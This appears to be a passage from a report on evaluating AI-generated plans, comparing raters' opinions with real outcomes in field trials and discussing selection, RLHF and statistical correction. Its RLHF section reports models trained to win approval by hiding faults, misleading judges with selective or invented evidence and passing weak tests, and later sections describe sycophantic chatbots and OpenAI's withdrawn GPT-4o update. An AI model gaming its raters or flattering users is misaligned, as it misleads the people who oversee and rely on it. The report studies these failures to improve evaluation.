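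Balepur and colleagues then gave four language models the same information the users had seen and asked them to predict which outputs the users would dislike. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. Better instructions or extra training might have helped, but a developer who relied on these models would have missed much of what the users cared about.

In the same study, the assistant highlighted the parts of a report that followed each approved action. When it highlighted nothing for an action, some users assumed the report didn't cover that action, although the highlighting may have failed. One user avoided complex actions until the assistant seemed to understand the basics, so their choices partly reflected how much they trusted it.

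Evaluators can get more from users by asking questions that they are able to answer:

- Is this the goal you had in mind?
- Are there any steps you wouldn't take, and why?
- Have you carried out the plan yet?
- If it worked, how do you know?

The last question separates people who checked the result from those who relied on the model's account of it. The customer with the T-shirts might have answered that he was relying on the agent's message. An evaluator could then compare his answer with the order database, and do the same for a random sample of dissatisfied customers to find the base rate.

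## Trials that measured both opinion and outcome

In the customer-service study, the raters never received the service, and in the study of research ideas, reviewers scored proposals that other people carried out. Several other studies come closer to ordinary use because researchers gave people a model's advice, let them decide what to do with it, and recorded both an opinion and a later result. Most of these studies are randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the advice. They measure whether people do better with the advice than without it, which isn't quite the same as whether the advice was correct, since people can ignore a good plan or repair a bad one.

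### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as fast-food stalls and poultry farms. They gave 322 owners an assistant built on GPT-4 that answered questions over WhatsApp, usually with three to five suggestions. The other 318 got a written business guide, which almost nobody mentioned using. Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profit in four surveys.

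On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. However, the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports opposite effects in two groups. Owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant. Those above the median may have done over 15% better, but this gain just misses statistical significance (p = 0.07).

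Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among the weaker businesses, 39% of owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among owners with it. Lower prices and more advertising reduce profit if they don't bring in enough extra sales. Owners of stronger businesses made more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding a different source of power for blackouts. This explanation is less certain than the effects on profit because it comes from an exploratory analysis of the owners' own descriptions.

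The study's measure of opinion is weak because it doesn't separate the assistant's advice from advice from other sources, such as relatives and suppliers. In the online appendix, Otis and colleagues describe survey questions about the quality and relevance of all the advice owners had received in the past month. The assistant had no consistent effect on the answers, even among the owners whose businesses it had hurt.

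Another measure of opinion did match the results. Owners described changes to their businesses in surveys that didn't prompt them to mention the assistant. Among the stronger businesses, owners who had the assistant were 10.8 percentage points more likely to credit it than similar owners without it. Among the weaker ones, the difference was only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. So the group that probably gained also gave more praise. But roughly nine in ten owners of stronger businesses who had the assistant didn't mention it, so praise would be a poor guide to whether any one owner had benefited.

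Owners would also have found it hard to notice a loss, because average monthly profit across the whole study rose by about a third between the surveys before and after the assistant was introduced. For example, an owner whose profit rose from 10,000 to 11,700 shillings after she took the assistant's advice might be delighted, even though it would have risen to 13,000 without the advice.

### Safer notes and similar patients

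Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows green for no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians have to read red alerts but can ignore the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of its authors.

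The researchers collected three kinds of evidence:

- A panel of 108 doctors reviewed notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.
- Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the effect substantial.
- In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference wasn't statistically significant.

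The clinicians' approval is hard to interpret. During the study, Penda coached them to use the tool and told them how they ranked against colleagues in resolving its red alerts. The coaching and rankings may have encouraged favorable answers, even though the survey was anonymous.

The patients' answers don't contradict the doctors' ratings. The fall from 4.3% to 3.8% is a relative drop of about 12%, close to the 13% fall in treatment errors. The tool may have helped patients about as much as the ratings suggest, or not at all. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls, which adds to the doubt.

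A later trial used a stricter outcome, whether experts judged that a patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Adjusting for the groups' different mixes of clinics and clinicians reversed the difference, to an estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with plausible values from 13 fewer to one more.

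Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits again preferred the AI group's records. The odds that they rated a treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the tool. One of the research centers involved announced the trial under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The experts' ratings support that headline, but some checks of particular decisions don't. For example, clinicians handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with the tool and 46% without it. Those groups had only 145 and 170 patients, so the tool could still have helped or harmed.

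One possible explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. It reads what clinicians write and prompts them to fill gaps in it, and the experts judged much the same text. Suppose a clinician tells a mother to bring her child back if the fever lasts three days, but doesn't write it down. A reviewer may count the omission as an error. If the tool reminds the clinician to record the advice, the rating improves, but the child gets the same care.

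The trial may also have been too small to detect a benefit. If the tool cut the rate of treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.74%, a 13% reduction, a trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It would need more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. This trial had fewer than 5,000 in each group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

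Some benefits might also take longer than 14 days to appear. A Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a condition she would otherwise have missed in a child. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. If missing the condition would have made the child seriously ill only a year later, a 14-day follow-up would have recorded no benefit. Her account is good evidence that the tool can help, but one memorable case can't show how often it does.

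Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% of them to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified. If the experts were right, greater use of the tool might have helped patients more. But the experts were reading notes, which may have left out good reasons the clinicians had.

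### Reviewers who saw the patients

A study in Nigeria tested how much difference seeing the patient makes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 community health workers at two clinics write a care plan for each patient. The workers then read a language model's comments and revised the plan if they wished. For safety, nobody carried out either version. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions without being told which was which.

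The health workers said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. In their reports after each patient, they noted an error only 0.5% of the time, perhaps partly because reporting one meant filling in an explanation. But in a survey at the end, 56% agreed that the model had sometimes made errors.

The doctors who had seen the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. With the model's help, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. There were small gains in some areas, such as a fall of 2.5 percentage points in the share of plans that left out a needed medicine. But the revised plans also included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

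Academic doctors reviewed the written records of 59 of the patients, and their verdict was much more favorable.

| Reviewers of the same 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change with the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors who read the records | 63% | 15.8 points lower |
| Clinic doctors who had seen the patients | 93% | 3.6 points lower (not significant) |

The researchers chose these patients mainly because the clinic doctors had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between versions. This selection helps explain the 93% and means the figures don't apply to ordinary patients. The clinic doctors' estimate is also very uncertain because the sample was small.

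It isn't clear which doctors were right, and only a longer study that followed patients under each plan could settle it. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics expected the extra treatment to do more good, possibly because their advanced training had taught them more about long-term risks. The clinic doctors had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the drugs.

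Laboratory tests provided a partial check that didn't depend on either group's opinion. Abaluck and colleagues tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary tract infections and anemia. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They missed about as many real cases as before. These tests provide no evidence about the blood pressure patients, so they don't show that the academics were wrong.

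The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and its suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the clinic doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that would bring their plans closer to the doctor's. Like the Kenyan business owners, they had to choose from a mix of good and bad advice, and their satisfaction does not suggest that they found this difficult.

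### Sound advice that people don't use well

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) compared how well language models did alone with how well people did when using them. They gave 1,298 members of the British public invented medical cases and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of help to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

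When the researchers gave the cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of help 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Some left out symptoms the model needed, and others didn't act on a correct suggestion. An expert who rated only the models' answers to complete descriptions would have expected users to do much better. The study provides less evidence about satisfaction, since it mainly compares the models' accuracy with their users' accuracy.

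Advice can also do harm by taking up attention. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested an assistant in a military simulation run by CAE, a training company. Ten employees with no military experience protected a secure site by sending a drone, guards and other units to investigate and deal with threats. Each person did four ten-minute sessions, with either 5 or 14 threats, and with or without the assistant.

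The research team read the assistant's suggestions and judged most of them credible, but didn't formally check their accuracy. In one response, the assistant offered extra armed units that didn't exist. The table gives the average results.

| Measure | 5 threats, no assistant | 5 threats, assistant | 14 threats, no assistant | 14 threats, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
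| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |

In the busy sessions, participants investigated about two fewer threats with the assistant than without it, a statistically significant drop. The other differences could be due to chance. Price and colleagues conclude that performance was comparable overall. This is true of threats resolved, but it understates the drop in investigations.

Eye tracking suggests that one cause was the time participants spent looking at the assistant's text, which was about a fifth of the total and left correspondingly less for watching the map. A suggestion to send the armed unit may have been sound, but someone reading it could miss an intruder elsewhere. Reviewers who read the suggestions afterwards didn't have to watch the map at the same time, so they couldn't see this drawback.

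The participants' opinions partly matched the results. Their average trust in the assistant fell from 70 in the quiet sessions to 52.5 in the busy ones, where the assistant seems to have hurt their performance. However, people may trust any tool less when they are struggling. The sample was also tiny, and trained staff might have needed less time to read and judge the suggestions.

### Developers who felt faster

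A trial by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found an unusually clear gap between opinion and outcome, though it measured whether people felt that AI had saved them time, not whether a plan was correct. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

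The programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. They did each task only once, so they could not directly compare how long it took with and without AI. Waiting for a model to write code may also feel easier than writing it, even if it takes longer.

The result applies to tools from early 2025 and to programmers who already knew their projects well. In METR's 2026 follow-up, programmers appeared to work faster with newer tools, but METR considered the estimates unreliable. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some held back tasks they especially wanted to do with it. If AI helps most with those tasks, leaving them out makes it look less useful than it is. The follow-up therefore can't show whether programmers still overestimate the time they save.

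### Why opinions and outcomes differed

The table compares the studies that recorded an opinion. The last column gives the most likely reasons for each gap, but none of the studies could fully separate them.

| Study | Opinion | Result | Likely reasons for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan businesses | Ratings of advice from all sources barely changed | Weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse | Owners chose unsuitable suggestions and couldn't see what they would otherwise have earned |
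| Penda, 2025 study | Doctors found 13% fewer treatment errors | Slightly fewer patients still felt ill, but not significantly | Few patients had a bad outcome, and better notes may have raised the ratings |
| Penda, later trial | Experts preferred the treatment plans | No significant difference in treatment failure | The same two reasons, and clinicians ignored some sound advice |
| Nigerian clinics | Health workers said the model helped in 95% of cases | Tests showed no clear improvement | The advice was mixed, and health workers couldn't pick out the good parts |
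| Military simulation | Researchers found most suggestions credible | Fewer threats investigated in busy sessions | Reading the advice took attention from the task |
| Programmers | Believed they were 20% faster | 19% slower | They couldn't compare the same task with and without AI |

The simplest explanation for a gap between opinion and outcome is that the recommendation was wrong, but only the Nigerian study offers much direct evidence of this, and even that study used a doctor's plan as its standard. In Kenya, the same advice to cut prices might help a shop with spare stock and ruin one that barely covers its costs. Whether such advice is right depends on who will follow it, so an expert rating it would need to know the business and guess which suggestions its owner was likely to choose.

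Opinion and outcome agreed in some cases, but agreement doesn't always show that opinion is a good measure. In the later Penda trial, 826 patients rated their satisfaction. The median was 4 in both groups, and treatment failure didn't differ significantly between them. But patients never saw the tool, so their ratings could hardly have shown whether the advice was better. The Kenyan business owners who credited the advice without being asked are more informative, because they had used it and seen what their businesses earned afterwards.

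Evaluators can design a trial to show where a gap comes from:

1. Ask experts who know the case to rate the model's advice and the user's final decision separately. If the advice is good and the decision is bad, the problem is how people use it.
2. Where a simulator exists, have a program carry out the advice exactly, and compare the result with that of people who can choose what to follow. In the military simulation, this would have shown whether the suggestions worked when nobody had to stop and read them.
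3. Before the trial, calculate how small an effect it could detect. If the answer is larger than any benefit the advice could plausibly have, use a more common outcome, a longer follow-up or more people.
4. Ask users to estimate how they would have done without the advice, then compare their estimates with the control group's results. METR's trial could measure the programmers' error because it asked them this.

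## Using the scores to select, train and release systems

Companies collect ratings mainly to make decisions. A company might carry out the highest-scoring plan, train its model to write plans that score well, or release the model because its average score is good. Each of these uses favors plans that score higher than they should, so ratings that are fairly accurate for an ordinary set of plans can still mislead people who act on them.

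### Picking the best of ten

Suppose a model writes ten repair plans and the on-call engineer runs the one with the highest rating. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the top-rated of ten plans scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. But a plan can come first because it is good or because the rater overestimated it, and often both are true. The expected gain in real quality is therefore smaller:

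expected real gain = 1.54 × correlation between ratings and true quality

The correlation can be weak, like the 0.16 that Si and colleagues found for human research ideas, or strong, like the 0.77 for the average forecast in DellaVigna and Pope's study. The table shows the gain, in standard deviations, for correlations of 0.2 and 0.7.

| Plans to choose from | Average score of the top-rated plan | Real gain if the correlation is 0.2 | Real gain if it is 0.7 |
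|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 2.27 |

Choosing from ten plans using the more accurate ratings yields a better plan than choosing from a thousand using the less accurate ones. A language model can write a thousand plans cheaply, but the company would do better to spend its money on more skilled raters or on giving its raters the records they need.

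Picking the top-rated plan helps a little even when ratings correlate only weakly with true quality. Suppose that 60% of repair plans work, and that a plan works whenever its true quality is above a fixed level. The top-rated of ten plans would work about 72% of the time if the correlation between rating and true quality were 0.2, and about 95% of the time if it were 0.7.

These figures assume that quality rises steadily with the rating, which may not hold for the highest scores. For example, if raters like detail, moderately detailed plans may be better than vague ones, but the most detailed plan in a thousand may contain many invented server names.

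The winning score also tends to overstate how good the plan is. If scores and quality have a correlation of 0.2, the plan's real advantage is on average a fifth of its advantage in score. A second rater will usually give it a lower, more realistic score, because the errors that raised the first score won't recur.

### How training can raise approval alone

Selection chooses among plans the model has already written, while training changes what it writes. A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. Correctness affects the training only to the extent that the raters can recognize it.

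A model can win more approval either by no longer making the mistakes that raters notice or by making those mistakes harder to notice. In the invented set of 100 repair plans, 60 work. A rater as skilled as the experts in *EduPanel* would catch 44% of the failing plans and wrongly reject 10% of the working ones.

| | Plans that work | Plans the rater approves |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 76 |
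| After training that fixes the faults the rater catches | 78 | 92 |
| After training that hides those faults | 60 | 94 |

Approval rises by about the same amount whether a model learns to write plans with fewer faults or learns to hide the faults. A developer who saw only the approval rate would slightly prefer the model that hides them. Running a random sample of each model's plans from before and after training would show which model's plans had improved.

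*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. One small model, now long out of date, answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each and the story available to read. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

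| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Rise in wrong outputs accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 23.5 |
| Questions | Reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 24.1 |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 18.3 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training, the question-answering model more often supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Programs written after training were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote. The researchers had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests because students in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, most of them simple.

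The study's findings are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the study's code cut the stories short during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. The reward models didn't receive the story at all, so they couldn't tell a true argument from one that merely sounded true.

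Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three settings with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. This time predicted approval and accuracy rose together, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from seeing the full stories.

In this case, training on feedback improved both measures, but the approval came from a reward model. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study or rerun the other two settings. They say the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic because human judges often lack the full facts too.

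The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about what training does when everyone has the facts. But many experts who review plans don't have the facts. If a company trains a model on ratings from doctors who see a care plan but not the patient's records, the doctors can reward the plan for sounding right, but they can't tell whether it matches the records.

### Scorers that get worse during training

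A scorer that is accurate at the start of a model's training may be inaccurate by the end, because the model stops writing the kind of output the scorer learned from. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured this decline in an experiment where a model learned to write proposals for improving language models and an automatic scorer predicted how well they would work. The researchers compared a fixed scorer with one they recalibrated on newer records as training went on.

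| Training step | Fixed scorer agreed with real results | Recalibrated scorer agreed with real results |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 78% | 68% |
| 64 | 52% | 65% |
| 128 | 43% | 62% |

Agreement here means that a proposal's score and its real result are both above or both below the average for its group. By the last step in the table, 55% of the proposals that the fixed scorer rewarded had below-average real results, up from 18% at step 16. For the recalibrated scorer, the share stayed between 30% and 36%.

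The fixed scorer was better at first, so a developer who tested both scorers only at the start would have chosen the wrong one. These scorers were programs, but the same could happen with human raters. An engineer who has learned to spot the mistakes of last year's model may miss those of a model trained to satisfy engineers.

### Users who reward agreement

Developers can also train models on user feedback, which often comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under replies. Such training can make a chatbot sycophantic, because users may reward it for agreeing with them.

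Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots agree with users and how people respond to it. The 11 models tested, which included GPT-4o and others of its generation, endorsed what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did. They also took the poster's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

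In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was less ready to agree. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, by 9% according to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which reports the same difference in an experiment where people read about invented situations. A company choosing between the two chatbots by users' ratings would have released the sycophantic one.

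The live experiment can't show that the advice was wrong, because nobody else judged who was at fault in those conflicts. The researchers also measured people's intentions rather than their actions. But in two other experiments, which used dilemmas where Reddit readers had blamed the person asking, the effects on people's judgments and intentions were larger.

A warmer or more machine-like tone didn't significantly change those effects, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. Giving all replies the same style or hiding their source may therefore do little to correct for sycophancy.

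OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

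Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, automatic tests of the model's behavior looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

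The experts' doubts were a better guide than users' approval in this case, but the experts hadn't identified the fault either. Some were more worried about the model's tone, and no test before the release measured sycophancy. One case can't show how often such doubts are right, and companies have little reason to publish accounts of releases that experts disliked but that went well. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over such concerns even when users' ratings are good.

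Thumbs-up ratings have other biases that matter for plans. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes work on making chatbots more engaging, found that users gave a thumbs-up to final answers but seldom to clarifying questions. Training on those ratings would discourage questions. A model planning someone's move might stop asking for the date and write a plan for the wrong week. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

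The team's predictions of users' thumbs-ups mostly agreed with its main measure on which versions of the chatbot were better. The team still found the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward in training, and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. So a rating can be accurate enough to compare models but not to train them.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

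Because human ratings are expensive, many developers use an LLM judge and compare a sample of its scores with human raters' scores. This comparison shows whether the judge can replace those raters. If the raters tend to overlook a missing rollback step, a judge that also overlooks it will pass the check.

Validating an AI judge against expert ratings can also penalize the judge for being right. In *EduPanel*, the AI judge flagged a mistake about DNA that all 12 experts had accepted. A comparison with those experts' ratings would have counted this as the judge's error.

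Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with experts' ratings, and the experts' ratings correlate at 0.3 with results. If the judge's scores contain no information about results beyond what is in the experts' ratings, they correlate with results at 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere between −0.33 and 0.81, so the judge's agreement with experts doesn't show whether it predicts very well which plans work or tends to give higher scores to plans that fail.

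*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) relied on judges of this kind. It gave ten models 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. Each task had hidden constraints, for example that the house has no iron or that the user dislikes tools that produce high heat. A model learned of a constraint only after proposing a plan that broke it, and then had to revise the plan.

One language model checked each plan against the constraints, and three others scored it from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including safety, physical plausibility (whether the tools could have the claimed effects) and effectiveness (whether the plan would achieve the goal). To count as correct, a plan had to satisfy every constraint and average at least 4 on every quality. GPT-5 did best, with 67.75% of its final plans counted as correct, but nobody carried out any of the plans.

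Liu and colleagues checked the constraint judge and the quality judges separately. Three people reviewed 166 plans for constraint violations, and the constraint judge's count exactly matched the majority's in about 90% of cases. This is fairly good evidence that the judge counts violations accurately, because a reader can check details such as whether a plan uses an iron.

The evidence for the quality scores is weaker. Eight PhD-level annotators rated the final plans from 240 conversations. More than 80% of their scores were within one point of the judges' average. On six of the eight qualities, the scores matched exactly in at least 60% of cases. The rate was lower for physical plausibility and effectiveness, the two qualities most relevant to whether a plan would work. The models also had their lowest average score on effectiveness, so low scores on it probably caused many of the failures.

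Changing the pass mark by one point can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. When Liu and colleagues lowered the pass mark from 4 to 3, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 67.75% to 84.69%, and when they raised it to 5, accuracy fell to 14.66%. The ranking of the models changed much less, although GPT-5-Mini overtook GPT-5 at the two highest pass marks. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which models plan best than of how many of their plans are good enough. Even rankings need careful interpretation when models' scores are close, as the customer-service study found.

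Only one person rated each conversation's final plan, so the study can't show how much the annotators would have agreed. The annotators also used the same definitions and scoring examples as the judges. This makes the comparison fair, but any fault in the definitions would affect both sets of scores.

Some of these plans would be easy to test. If people tried 50 of them at home, Liu and colleagues could compare the judges' and the annotators' scores with the results. The annotators might be less accurate than the judges.

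### Combining many ratings with a few results

Few organizations can carry out every plan, but many can rate a thousand and carry out a hundred. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that uses the results of the plans carried out to correct the ratings, whether those come from experts or an LLM judge.

Suppose a company has 1,000 repair plans and wants to know what share work. A judge forecasts each plan's chance of success, and engineers then run 100 randomly chosen plans in a simulator.

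1. Average the forecasts for the 900 plans that nobody ran. Suppose the average is 70%.
2. For each of the 100 plans that the engineers ran, subtract the forecast from the result, counting a success as 100% and a failure as 0%. If 60 plans worked and their forecasts averaged 74%, the average difference is −14 percentage points. Statisticians call this correction the rectifier.
3. Add the correction to the first average. The estimate is 70 − 14 = 56%.
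4. Calculate a confidence interval that allows for random error in both averages.

The estimate is lower than the 60% success rate among the plans that the engineers ran, because those plans had slightly higher forecasts than the rest (74% against 70%). The difference suggests that the random sample happened to include some better plans, but it justifies lowering the estimate only if the forecasts predict success.

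A later version of the method, called PPI++, therefore gives the forecasts a weight:

estimate = 60% − weight × (74% − 70%)

A weight of 0 ignores the forecasts, and a weight of 1 gives the same answer as the four steps. The best weight is:

weight = correlation × (standard deviation of results ÷ standard deviation of forecasts) × (900 ÷ 1,000)

If the standard deviations are 49 points for the results and 34 for the forecasts, a correlation of 0.7 gives a weight of about 0.9 and an estimate of 56.4%. A correlation of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.26 and an estimate of 59.0%.

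The forecasts make the estimate more precise, as if the engineers had run more plans:

equivalent number of executions = 100 ÷ (1 − correlation² × 900 ÷ 1,000)

| Correlation between forecasts and results | 100 executions are worth | Margin of error for a 60% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 0.2 | 104 | ±9.4 points |
| 0.5 | 129 | ±8.5 points |
| 0.7 | 179 | ±7.2 points |

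With a correlation of 0.2, rating all 1,000 plans is worth about four more executions. If an expert took ten minutes per plan, the ratings would take 167 hours, and running four more plans would almost certainly cost less. The ratings would be worth 79 more executions if the correlation were 0.7, which could easily justify the work. Adding more ratings soon stops helping, since even unlimited ratings would make the 100 executions worth no more than 196 at that correlation.

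The weight protects the evaluator from poor forecasts. In this example, using a weight of 1 when the correlation is 0.2 would make the 100 executions only as informative as about 79 without forecasts, so ignoring the forecasts would be better.

Leaving out the correction is riskier still. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared their method with treating the predictions as results on several real datasets. In every case, the confidence interval from the uncorrected predictions missed the true value. A separate paper, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), found that the corrected method gave valid intervals and that the uncorrected approach generally didn't. To decide how many plans to rate and how many to run, an evaluator can use the software that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

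As in any test of ratings, the engineers must randomly choose which plans to run and adjust for any uneven sampling. Otherwise the correction may be wrong for the plans they didn't run. The judge must also score all the plans in the same way, without seeing any results.

The 100 results also have to be real. If a company replaces them with 100 expert reviews, the method will estimate what proportion of the 1,000 plans the experts would have approved, and the estimate will still include any errors the experts share. Even with real results, the method estimates how many plans work but can't identify which ones.

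### What a release report should state

A company that uses ratings to decide whether to release a planning system should publish enough information for readers to judge how much the ratings show about whether the plans are correct. The table lists the main items to publish, using the invented repair plans as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Engineers ran every plan in a simulator. A plan succeeded if the service worked afterwards and no orders were lost. |
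| Raters | Two on-call engineers, who saw the logs but not who or what had written the plans. Each had caught 9 of 20 planted faults in an earlier test. |
| Agreement | The engineers gave the same verdict on 80 of 100 plans (kappa 0.375). Both accepted 70, both rejected 10, and they split on 20. |
| Base rate | 60 of the 100 plans worked. |
| False acceptances | 25 of the 70 plans that both engineers accepted failed (36%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 47%). |
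| Untested conditions | Outages that affect two services at once, plans carried out by new staff, and any later version of the model. |

The false acceptances show that an engineer who trusted an approved plan would be wrong more than a third of the time. If the company reported only the agreement and the number of accepted plans, the system would still look ready for use.

A report of no false acceptances also needs a confidence interval. If engineers run 50 approved plans and all of them work, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. That rate may be acceptable for plans to restart a web page but not for plans to evacuate a hospital.

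The company should also say whether it used the ratings to choose or train the system. If it tried 20 versions and released the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, and rating a new set of plans would give a fairer one. If it trained the model on the engineers' approval, it needs results from plans not used in training, because the model may have learned to write plans that those engineers approve whether or not the plans work.

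Untested conditions are the easiest thing to leave out of a report because nobody has numbers for them. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it released the GPT-4o update. Saying so might have given the testers who thought the model felt off something specific to look for, though it would not have revealed the fault by itself.
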